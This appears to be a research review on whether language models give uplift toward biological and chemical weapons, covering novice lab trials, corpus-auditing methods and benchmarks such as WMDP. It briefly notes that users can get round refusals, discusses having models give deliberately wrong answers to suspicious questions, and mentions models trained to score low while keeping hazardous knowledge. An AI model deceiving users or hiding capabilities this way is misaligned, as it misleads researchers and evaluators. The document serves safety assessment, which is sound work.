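
Developers train released models to refuse requests for hazardous procedures, so a procedure that a model has learned may never reach a user. It is uncertain how much protection this gives. Scale AI, which has studied how novices use models for biology tasks, warns that users can easily recognise refusals and find ways around them.

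### Is the statement complete and correct?

The tests of everyday procedures give some reason for doubt, because even GPT 5 often had critical failures, especially in longer procedures. Weapons procedures are presumably longer than most recipes, and fewer web pages explain them. However, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports a finding that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a dangerous virus from synthetic DNA.

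A user may be able to recover from a critical failure in one answer by asking what went wrong, but only if they notice the problem and can describe it. A trained biologist might spot a wrong setting before starting, while a novice might find out weeks later that nothing grew and have no idea why.

Scale AI suggests that developers could exploit this weakness by having models give plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk questions. These answers might waste more of an attacker's time than a refusal would. They would also mislead any legitimate researcher whose question looked suspicious, which seems a serious drawback in a tool that scientists are supposed to trust.

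### Can an untrained person carry it out?

Scholars who studied past weapons programmes found that teams with written instructions and money still struggled to reproduce work that others had already done. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article from Georgetown University, applies this lesson to AI. It argues that risk assessments give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down, and too little to tacit knowledge and the difficulty of making separate stages of development work together. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* makes a similar argument about delicate laboratory work, which depends on muscle memory and sense memory that people acquire from hands-on mentors.

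Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that this barrier is largely an illusion, and that safety assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security. One of their examples is an extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The example shows that this is possible but not how many others tried and failed, and success in chemistry may be a poor predictor of success with living cells.

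The two sides may partly be talking about different kinds of tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separates three. Somatic knowledge is physical, such as the feel of using a pipette, and a chatbot may do little to convey it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a method that people could put into words but rarely do. Communal knowledge comes from combining several fields of expertise. A model that is trained on a wide range of text and can answer questions could plausibly supply much of the last two.

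This is also the main reason to be careful with the historical studies. The programmes they describe had documents but nothing that could answer questions about a failed experiment at any hour. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects language models to help users troubleshoot their work and to substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire. Anthropic reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them.

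That test poses written questions, and real laboratory records are messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from published figures may miss. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments up to a decision point and asked them to choose the next step. Across 20 tasks, the two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

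Giving the agents one-sentence hints indicated that they already had the knowledge they needed. Like Ryle's poor chess player, they seem to have trouble seeing when to apply it. The score may be somewhat harsh, though, because the criteria follow the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best way to find out whether models help untrained people in a laboratory is to observe them working in one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that did this in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, although half came from biological fields. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind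 and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous conversations.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence had three tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

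Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with internet access only (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The details look somewhat better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also split the laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Both groups still rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

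That last finding complicates the dispute over tacit knowledge. Biologists traditionally learn to keep cells alive from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without one. They may well have learned some of the skill from video demonstrations. If so, tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than Olvera's account suggests, but much of the help is available to anyone without a language model.

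### What the null result excludes

A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none. Hong and colleagues express the main result as a risk ratio, the completion rate with models divided by the rate without them:

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

The 95% confidence interval, which covers the ratios reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% completion rate by the upper end gives about 17%. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable, say, a quarter of novices to finish the sequence, but it does not rule out that the models doubled the completion rate or lowered it.

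The trial was too small to settle this because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes among the participants with models would have put that group ahead.

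After seeing how few people finished the core sequence, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, including two outside that sequence. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The main result has the same upper limit, but it concerns finishing the whole sequence. Because the researchers chose the combined analysis after the fact, it gives reason to expect a modest benefit but does not demonstrate one.

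The result still surprised people who had thought about the question. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict it. The median forecast was that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were the furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

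Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a reader who expected a large effect, the results justify a reduction of about that size, perhaps a little larger, but they don't show that the risk is gone.

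Newer models could also produce a different result. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI capabilities, adds that novices may be slow to learn how to use a model well. For example, 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image. However, participants who used models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use might not have helped.

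The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

The novices could have failed because they lacked manual skill or because the models misled them. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the trial to find out. It focuses on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before starting bench work.

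The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) produced the correct result. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones, so their failures don't by themselves show a lack of manual skill. Only 29 people used the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. Counting only those people, the success rate at the bench was 41% (12 of 29).

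So a good part of the failure happened in planning, where a model should be most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they identified, and they expect future trials could find more uplift. But their analysis does not rule out a role for tacit knowledge. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and the people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with.

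### Could the person have done as well without the model?

The result of an uplift study depends strongly on the task and the comparison group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This is very weak evidence because the groups were so small, and experts helped participants who got stuck.

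Uplift appears much larger on tasks done by computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as a group with only the internet. The ratio between this figure and the 1.4 from the laboratory trial is meaningless because they measure different things, but both fit the view that models help more with analysis than with physical work.

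Gupta and colleagues, a team mostly from Amazon, ran the broadest of these studies, with 527 participants across four fields. Participants wrote a plan with a search engine, wrote one with the model, or wrote one without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. A gain counted as material uplift only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range.

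| Field | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level (%) | Material uplift | Experts' estimate of the chance of delivery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69 | No | 11 |
| Biological | 19 | No | 7 |
| Radiological | 68 | Yes | 23 |
| Nuclear | 26 | No | 8 |

In the chemical row, experts rated most of the plans highly, yet people using the model did not produce technically better plans than people using a search engine. The practical organisation of revised plans improved somewhat, but not enough to meet the standard. An auditor who looked only at the quality of the model's instructions would have judged the chemical and radiological fields equally worrying.

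"No material uplift" can include gains too small to reach the cut-off. Nobody carried out the plans, so the last column contains informed guesses. In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further and updated the filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed their thresholds when they tested it again.

A developer can also ask how much a new model adds to models that people can already get. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing open model, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection says that the results were not statistically significant and that the trial covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work. Even a large trial of this design would find no difference if both models helped novices equally, although both groups might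 have done far better than people with only a search engine.

All of these studies concern people with little training, and people with more may not face the same barriers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use models to fill gaps in their knowledge. For a chemist moving into biology, it matters much less whether an untrained person could carry out the procedure, and the results from novices could be a poor guide.

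### Four hard cases

Under the working definition suggested by the four premises, a procedure is hazardous if carrying it out would cause or enable serious harm, and if a model's version of it would give some realistic user uplift towards that harm. This definition is easy to apply to a weapon recipe but harder to apply to material that has another purpose.

A laboratory protocol for making a vaccine is a typical case of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve beneficial or harmful goals. Some of the steps for handling a virus may be the same whatever the person intends to do with it. An auditor who went by the stated goal would clear the page, but assuming the worst possible goal would mean flagging much of virology. Norman and Bailey, in a *Nature* article quoted by Homeland Security News Wire, want policies on such research to reflect new risks from AI while acknowledging the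 benefits of modifying viruses. An auditor would have to ask how much of a harmful procedure the protocol contains and who could use it. The main concern is people with skills between those of a novice, who would probably fail at the bench, and those of a virologist, who probably has the protocol already.

A security-testing tutorial teaches readers to break into a computer system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses. Running the same commands without the owner's permission is a crime, and the text doesn't show whether a reader has permission. The need for tacit knowledge also prevents less misuse here than in biology, because a computer can carry out many of the steps. The hazard depends heavily on which flaw the tutorial covers and whether it includes working code. A program that exploits an unfixed flaw in popular software could cause damage the same day, while a lesson about a flaw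 that everyone fixed years ago is almost useless to an attacker.

Advice on which household chemicals not to mix isn't a procedure, because a warning has no sequence of steps towards a goal. Someone could deliberately do what it warns against, but similar warnings are on the packaging, and a model that repeats them gives practically no uplift. Deleting them from the training data would make accidents more likely. A text would be hazardous if it added operational detail for causing harm on purpose.

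The hardest case is a set of harmless fragments that become hazardous only when someone combines them. Romero-Severson and colleagues face a similar problem in keeping their participants safe, and would reject a protocol whose materials are harmless separately but hazardous together, even if no step calls for mixing them. That rule works for one lab bench with a short list of materials. If an auditor applied it to a corpus of billions of pages, most chemistry textbooks would fail, since nearly any fact about a substance could be part of something dangerous.

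Ignoring combinations would be a mistake too. If joining the stages is the difficult part of a weapons programme, as the Georgetown article argues, then a model that could join them would provide uplift even if every page it learned from was harmless on its own. Whether models can do this is a separate question. Until that is settled, an auditor might reasonably concentrate on fragments that are rare, are hard to replace from other sources, and complete a procedure whose other parts are easy to find.

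## Searching a training corpus for hazardous procedures

After deciding which procedures count as hazardous, an auditor has to find them among billions of pages, nearly all of them harmless. The cheapest tool is a word list. Full-text indexes, trained classifiers and labelling by a large language model usually cost more, but between them they can find a phrase, identify a topic, or determine whether a page promotes something harmful or only reports it. None of the studies below used these tools to check whether a page contains steps that someone could follow.

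### Word lists

A program with a word list flags any page that contains a listed word. It is fast, and anyone can see why it flagged a page. But it flags a listed word regardless of how the word is used, and it misses pages that use a synonym, a misspelling or another language instead.

Word lists can flag harmless text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran a hate-speech list called HateBase on web text, and its five most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white". Most sentences with those phrases are presumably about marriage or the colour of an object.

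The study tested seven filters on five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents. The table gives the percentage of mentions of named people that each filter would remove. The study uses "post-colonial" for both people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
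| Obscenity word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The first five filters look for harmful language, and they mostly remove sentences about women at higher rates than sentences about men. Part of the gap reflects the subject matter, since the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed sentences was pornographic actor. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not check whether each removed sentence was harmful, so their percentages don't measure how often a filter is wrong.

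The last two filters select for quality. The Wikipedia filter removed 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those the other filters flagged as harmful. A clearly written weapons protocol would probably pass this filter too, so an auditor should not assume that quality filtering has removed hazardous instructions.

### Full-text indexes

Every change to a word list requires scanning the whole corpus again. A full-text index avoids this by recording in advance which documents contain each word and where it appears. An auditor can then search for a phrase, a combination of words or a range of spellings, and usually get results within seconds.

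Two studies tested this on the training data of Apertus, an open language model from the Swiss AI initiative. The first, *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025), indexed about 1.5 terabytes of web text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German and searched it for entries from a dictionary of slurs and insults. In the small Swiss German index, a search for the exact word found 15 documents on average. A looser search, which accepted other forms of a word and any one word of a longer entry, found 210. A search that also allowed misspellings found 520. However, matching by spelling can return unrelated words. For example, a search for "climat" can match "climax" as well as "climate".

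They also searched part of an English collection for the phrase "vaccines cause autism". The five best matches included a page that makes this claim, a page with the claim posed as a question and the answer "No", and a report of a court ruling against the claim. The index found the phrase, but someone still had to read the pages to see whether each one supported the claim.

The second study came closer to searching for hazardous procedures. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of Apertus's 15.2 trillion training tokens. The indexed data was mostly web text in English and many other languages, and the rest was mainly code and mathematics. They searched it in eight languages for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical weapons. At least one term appeared in about 3 million English documents, 580,000 German documents, and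 between 40,000 and 230,000 documents in each of Italian, French, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese and Serbo-Croatian.

Common chemicals had by far the highest counts, but Altemir Mariñas and colleagues judge that most of these mentions are unrelated to making weapons. Rarer terms that they consider unequivocally connected to weapons synthesis also appeared in substantial numbers outside English, so an auditor who searched only English text would miss those pages.

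However, they do not report reading the pages, and even a rare chemical name can appear in a regulation, a patent or a history book. An auditor can use the counts to decide where to look, but not to estimate how many weapons instructions the corpus contains. Common names are a poor place to start because they match millions of pages.

The indexing and searching, including trial runs, took 7,741 node-hours (a node is one machine in a supercomputer), less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus. Indexes that find only exact strings can be more compact. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and Choi, 2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on a single machine. Such an index misses paraphrases, as does the span matching described earlier.

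*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers use these indexes to publish a "Data Safety Report Card" with every dataset, showing how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur in it. The card would let outsiders compare datasets, though it has the same weaknesses as any word list.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can flag a page that contains none of the words on a keyword list. Maini and colleagues had an OpenAI model score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then trained much smaller models to reproduce the scores. The top score covers instructions for harmful acts, but also hate speech, violent threats and the publication of someone's personal details, so a page that scores 5 may contain no procedure.

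A classifier's precision is the share of flagged documents that really are hazardous, and its recall is the share of hazardous documents that it flags. Raising one usually lowers the other. Maini and colleagues prioritized recall, and when training their larger classifiers they weighted errors on unsafe pages 100 times as heavily as errors on safe ones. This suits a developer who would rather lose a good page than keep a bad one, but it suits an auditor less well because someone has to read the false alarms.

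A classifier can take less compute than an index. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a project that adds short ethical comments to training documents, reports running one of these classifiers over about 1.15 trillion tokens in 579 GPU-hours. With four GPUs to a node, that is about 126 node-hours per trillion tokens, compared with roughly 900 for the larger Swiss index. But auditors can run any number of new queries on the index, while a classifier for a new kind of hazard needs new training and another pass through the corpus.

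### Labelling by a language model

A large language model can follow written guidelines, including guidelines about intent. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents a prompt that has GPT-4o label web pages as Safe, Topical or Toxic in each of five categories of harm. A Topical page discusses a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report might, while a Toxic page promotes harm or explains how to cause it.

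They applied the prompt to a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb. They also trained a smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on the prompt's labels. The table shows the percentage of pages labelled Toxic, followed by the precision and recall of the prompt and of HarmFormer.

| Category | Common Crawl (%) | C4 (%) | FineWeb (%) | Prompt (precision / recall) | HarmFormer (precision / recall) |
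|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.44 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Any Toxic label | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

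Another 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb was Topical. So filtered collections can contain more discussion of harmful subjects than the raw web, probably because the filters remove shopping pages and keep news. All of these figures are for English text.

"Illegal activities" is the closest category to hazardous procedures, since it includes guides to fraud and hacking. Two experts labelled 491 pages to measure the prompt's accuracy, but only 21 were Toxic pages about illegal activities. One more or one fewer correct answer would change the recall for this category by about five percentage points.

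An author's intent is also an unreliable guide to whether a procedure is hazardous. Mendu and colleagues classify ethical hacking tutorials as Topical, which makes sense if the aim is to keep useful text in the training data. But an auditor who read only the Toxic pages would miss the security-testing tutorial discussed in the previous section, whose commands work the same way whatever its author intended.

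Results also depend heavily on the model that does the labelling. With the same prompt, GPT-4o found 79% of the Toxic pages, Gemini 2 Flash found 55%, Gemma 2 27B found 23%, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 found 3%. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt's wording for GPT-4o. Newer models may well do better, but an auditor who borrows a prompt should test it on the model they intend to use.

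Small models can also rate harmless text as unsafe. Maini and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses that lower a shade in bright light. The model scored it 4 out of 5, citing a "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergarten as moderately unsafe because of "illegal activity".

Like How2Mine, this method is too expensive for most auditors to run on a whole corpus. They could cut the cost by using a cheaper method first and having a large model check only the pages that method flags. The Deep Ignorance project, covered later, similarly used a word list followed by a classifier.

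### One billion documents

Suppose that 10,000 documents in a corpus of one billion are hazardous. If a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless documents, almost everything it flags will still be harmless.

If $\pi$ is the share of documents that are hazardous, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the share of harmless documents that the classifier wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

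The prevalence $\pi$ is 0.00001, the recall $r$ is 0.95 and the false positive rate $f$ is 0.01, so the precision is just under 0.1%. In a corpus of one billion documents, the classifier flags about 10 million, of which 9,500 are hazardous. Harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by about 100,000 to 1, so even a 1% false positive rate produces far more false flags than there are hazardous documents.

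A second classifier of the same quality could check the flagged documents. The table shows what would happen if the classifiers' errors were independent.

| Classifiers in sequence | Hazardous documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged | Precision (%) | Hazardous documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9,500 | 9,999,900 | 0.09 | 500 |
| Two | 9,025 | 99,999 | 8.3 | 975 |
| Three | 8,574 | 1,000 | 90 | 1,426 |

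Each added stage removes most of the remaining false alarms but loses another 5% of the hazardous documents. After two stages, about 109,000 documents are left, which would take a person about 9,000 hours to read at five minutes each.

The audit in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* shows the same problem in a real corpus. Its classifier gave 1.0% of documents the highest score, "severe". When Claude Opus 4.6 rescored almost a thousand of these, it rated 2.7% severe and 61% benign. The false alarms included spam, source code and safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's dangers so that people can handle it safely. Claude can also make mistakes, but they are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large.

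An auditor should not expect a prompt's precision on a test set to hold for a whole corpus. As many as a third of Mendu and colleagues' test pages were Toxic, compared with 2% to 4% of the pages in the three collections. If the prompt wrongly flagged harmless pages at the same rate on the ordinary web, its precision there would be well below 0.87. The drop may be smaller in practice, because the test set had a high proportion of difficult pages.

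Recall is harder to measure, because the missed documents are among those nobody has looked at. In the example, one classifier leaves 990 million documents unflagged, and 500 of them are hazardous. An auditor would have to read about 2 million unflagged documents, chosen at random, to expect to find one hazardous document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* checked only documents that the classifier had scored as harmful, so its check could not measure how many harmful documents the classifier missed. An easier test is to add known hazardous examples to a copy of the corpus and count how many the classifier finds, but this measures recall only for documents like those examples.

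### When both stages make the same mistake

The improvement to 8.3% assumes that the second classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents that reach it. But the first classifier has already wrongly flagged these documents, and the second is likely to make some of the same mistakes. If it always flags a tenth of them, perhaps safety data sheets, and 1% of the rest, about 1.09 million harmless documents remain after two stages. Precision is then 0.8%, compared with 8.3% if the classifiers' errors were independent.

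HarmFormer is more likely to share the GPT-4o prompt's errors because it was trained on labels the prompt produced. The prompt often labeled news reports of hateful statements as hateful, and HarmFormer does the same, so using one to check the other would leave many of these false alarms in place. HarmFormer's test labels also appear to come from the prompt, so its precision of 0.88 mostly measures agreement with the prompt and could miss errors that both make.

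Even classifiers that different teams built for different purposes flag some of the same sentences. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, Profanity-check flagged less than 1% of the mentions overall, but 35.8% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged. Some of these sentences were no doubt harmful, so the overlap does not measure shared errors. The two classifiers still disagreed about most of the sentences that FastText flagged, so an audit could reach quite different results depending on which one it used.

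A second stage is more likely to make different errors from the first if it looks for different evidence. For example, the first stage could search for the topic and the second for usable steps.

### From a topic to a usable procedure

A topic is relatively easy to detect because words related to it appear throughout a page. The slow-cooker recipe repeatedly mentions nuts, butter, sugar and glaze, so a classifier can miss several of these words and still recognise the subject. If someone deleted the cooking times and the instruction to remove the lid, a cook could no longer follow the recipe with any confidence, but a topic classifier would give the page much the same score because nearly all of its words would be unchanged.

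A few tokens can determine whether a procedure is usable, and a search cannot match a step that is missing. Long documents are also harder to classify. HarmFormer accepts at most 1,024 tokens, which may not cover a long protocol. Maini and colleagues' classifiers split a long page into pieces and keep the highest score. This helps find a hazardous passage, but the whole procedure may be spread across several pieces.

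To measure how complete the procedures are, an audit would first have to extract the goal and steps from each candidate page, which a version of How2Mine with looser filters could do. Specialists would then have to list the essential steps and settings for each hazardous goal, because web pages are not a reliable standard to check against. But a complete list for a weapons procedure would itself be hazardous, and few people could safely have access to it.

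The audit would also need a judge that detects critical failures. The human check of How2Score's judges left out specialist procedures, so an auditor would need a new test, such as one that uses harmless laboratory protocols with some steps deleted or changed. How well the result would carry over to hazardous procedures is uncertain.

The auditor would also have to specify the reader's level of skill. Scoring each page on its own would be a mistake, because if one page lacks a temperature and another gives it, the two together may be complete. The auditor would therefore have to group pages by goal and determine what someone could assemble from each group, which is much more work than sorting pages one at a time.

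Such an audit would also create a risk, because its results would rank the corpus's hazardous instructions by completeness. The auditor could delete the extracted steps and keep only scores and document identifiers. But anyone with access to the corpus could use the identifiers to find the pages, so the identifiers would need protection too.

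## Testing whether a model holds a hazardous procedure

A corpus audit shows what a model could have learned, but an auditor has to test the model to find out what it did learn. Outsiders can run these tests without seeing the training data. The table lists five kinds of task in rough order of difficulty, using the nut recipe as the example.

| Task | Example | What success suggests | What failure suggests |
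|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right answer | Choose the time on high from four options | The model knows the fact or guessed it from the options | It probably lacks the fact, if it was trying |
| Recall a fact | Give the time without seeing any options | It knows that detail | It lacks the detail, or the prompt did not bring it out |
| Write the procedure | Write all eight steps | It can state the procedure, if the grader is right | It may still know most of the steps |
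| Find a fault | Explain why the glaze stayed soft | It can help someone whose attempt went wrong | It may still be able to recite the recipe |
| Use tools | Program a kitchen robot to glaze nuts | It can do the parts that software can do | It lacks the knowledge or misused a tool |

The order is only rough. On the wikiHow procedures described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote valid steps more often than it picked the missing step from four candidates.

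### Recognising a right answer

Publishing an exam on weapons procedures would also reveal the answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a proxy benchmark, which tests harmless knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The first version of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) had 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

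The WMDP benchmark divides knowledge into three levels. General knowledge, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, is harmless, and everyone wants models to keep it. Instructions for a weapon are at the other extreme. WMDP tests the level in between, which includes expert virology and the skills that security researchers use to study software. Its questions cover knowledge that leads up to a hazardous method, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

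To build WMDP, academics and consultants described the stages of a possible attack and then wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team also removed sensitive material and anything covered by US export controls. They also designed WMDP to test unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. They therefore mostly chose knowledge useful for attack rather than defence, since unlearning biosafety rules would make a model worse.

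Li, Pan and colleagues consider a low score on WMDP more informative than a high one. A model that does badly probably lacks knowledge that an attacker would need, while a model that does well may still be unable to combine the facts into working steps. This is reasonable, but the inference from a low score holds only if models that lack the proxy knowledge also lack the hazardous knowledge. A model trained specifically to do badly on WMDP might still know a good deal about the subject.

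A four-choice question also can't show whether the model could write the full sequence of steps with their settings, though it can test a single step.

### When the options give away the answer

In the biology part of WMDP, the right answer is often the longest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Perhaps the question writers added qualifications to make the right answers accurate and put less work into the wrong ones. A 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues trained scored 52.8%, only about seven points higher than always choosing the longest option.

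One way to find questions with this kind of weakness is to show models the options without the question. Three models tested this way still chose the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported training cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP came out. All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly, and removing these left a subset of 868.

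The subset still contains questions that one or two of the models guessed correctly. The published rates imply that the three models would score about 27% to 34% on the subset without seeing the questions, which is close to chance. The subset may also leave out some good questions. If only one option is a true statement about viruses, a model can pick it without seeing the question, but it has to know something about viruses to do so.

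The other repair is to hide the options from the model. A program gives the model the question, measures its perplexity on each of the four answers separately, and counts the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Because perplexity averages over tokens, short answers have no automatic advantage. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076.

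The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each version.

| Model | All biology questions | 868-question subset | 1,076 questions, options hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 66.4 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |

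If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, its score is $k + (1-k)/4$. By this formula, Llama's score of 72.4% corresponds to knowing about 63% of the answers, and its score of 46.3% to knowing about 28%. The true share could lie between these figures, because hiding the options makes the test harder as well as removing clues. Llama also falls behind Tulu when the options are hidden, so an auditor could rank the two models differently depending on the version of the test.

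### Recalling a fact

Hiding the options brings the test closer to recall, but the model still does not write anything. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, has a stricter test called World Class Bio, in which the model writes its own answers to 96 questions on specialised biology that only a handful of experts could answer. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April 2026, higher than every expert who took the test except one, who had answered only two questions, both in their own field.

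Passing such a test is good evidence that a model knows a detail, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might give the detail if the question were worded differently. Neither result shows whether the model can put the details in the right order.

### Writing a full procedure

Early tests of written protocols made marking easier by standardising the steps. *BioPlanner* (2023) took public protocols from protocols.io, a site where scientists share their methods, and translated their steps into a fixed set of permitted actions. A program could then compare a model's actions with the original's. Actions are also the core of the right answer in SciRecipe-Eval, a more recent test. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) introduces SciRecipe-Eval and criticises most tests of protocol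 generation for simply asking a model to restate the original.

Comparing actions would reveal that a recipe leaves out the butter. It might miss a wrong cooking time, because "cook the nuts" is the same action at 15 minutes or 50.

Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, test whether models can change a protocol to suit a new experiment. They compared published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for their own work, and turned the differences into 149 tasks in ordinary laboratory biology. Each task has a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must contain, with a weight $w_i$ for each criterion. A grader gives each criterion a mark $s_i$ of 0, 1 or 2, and the final score is

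$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

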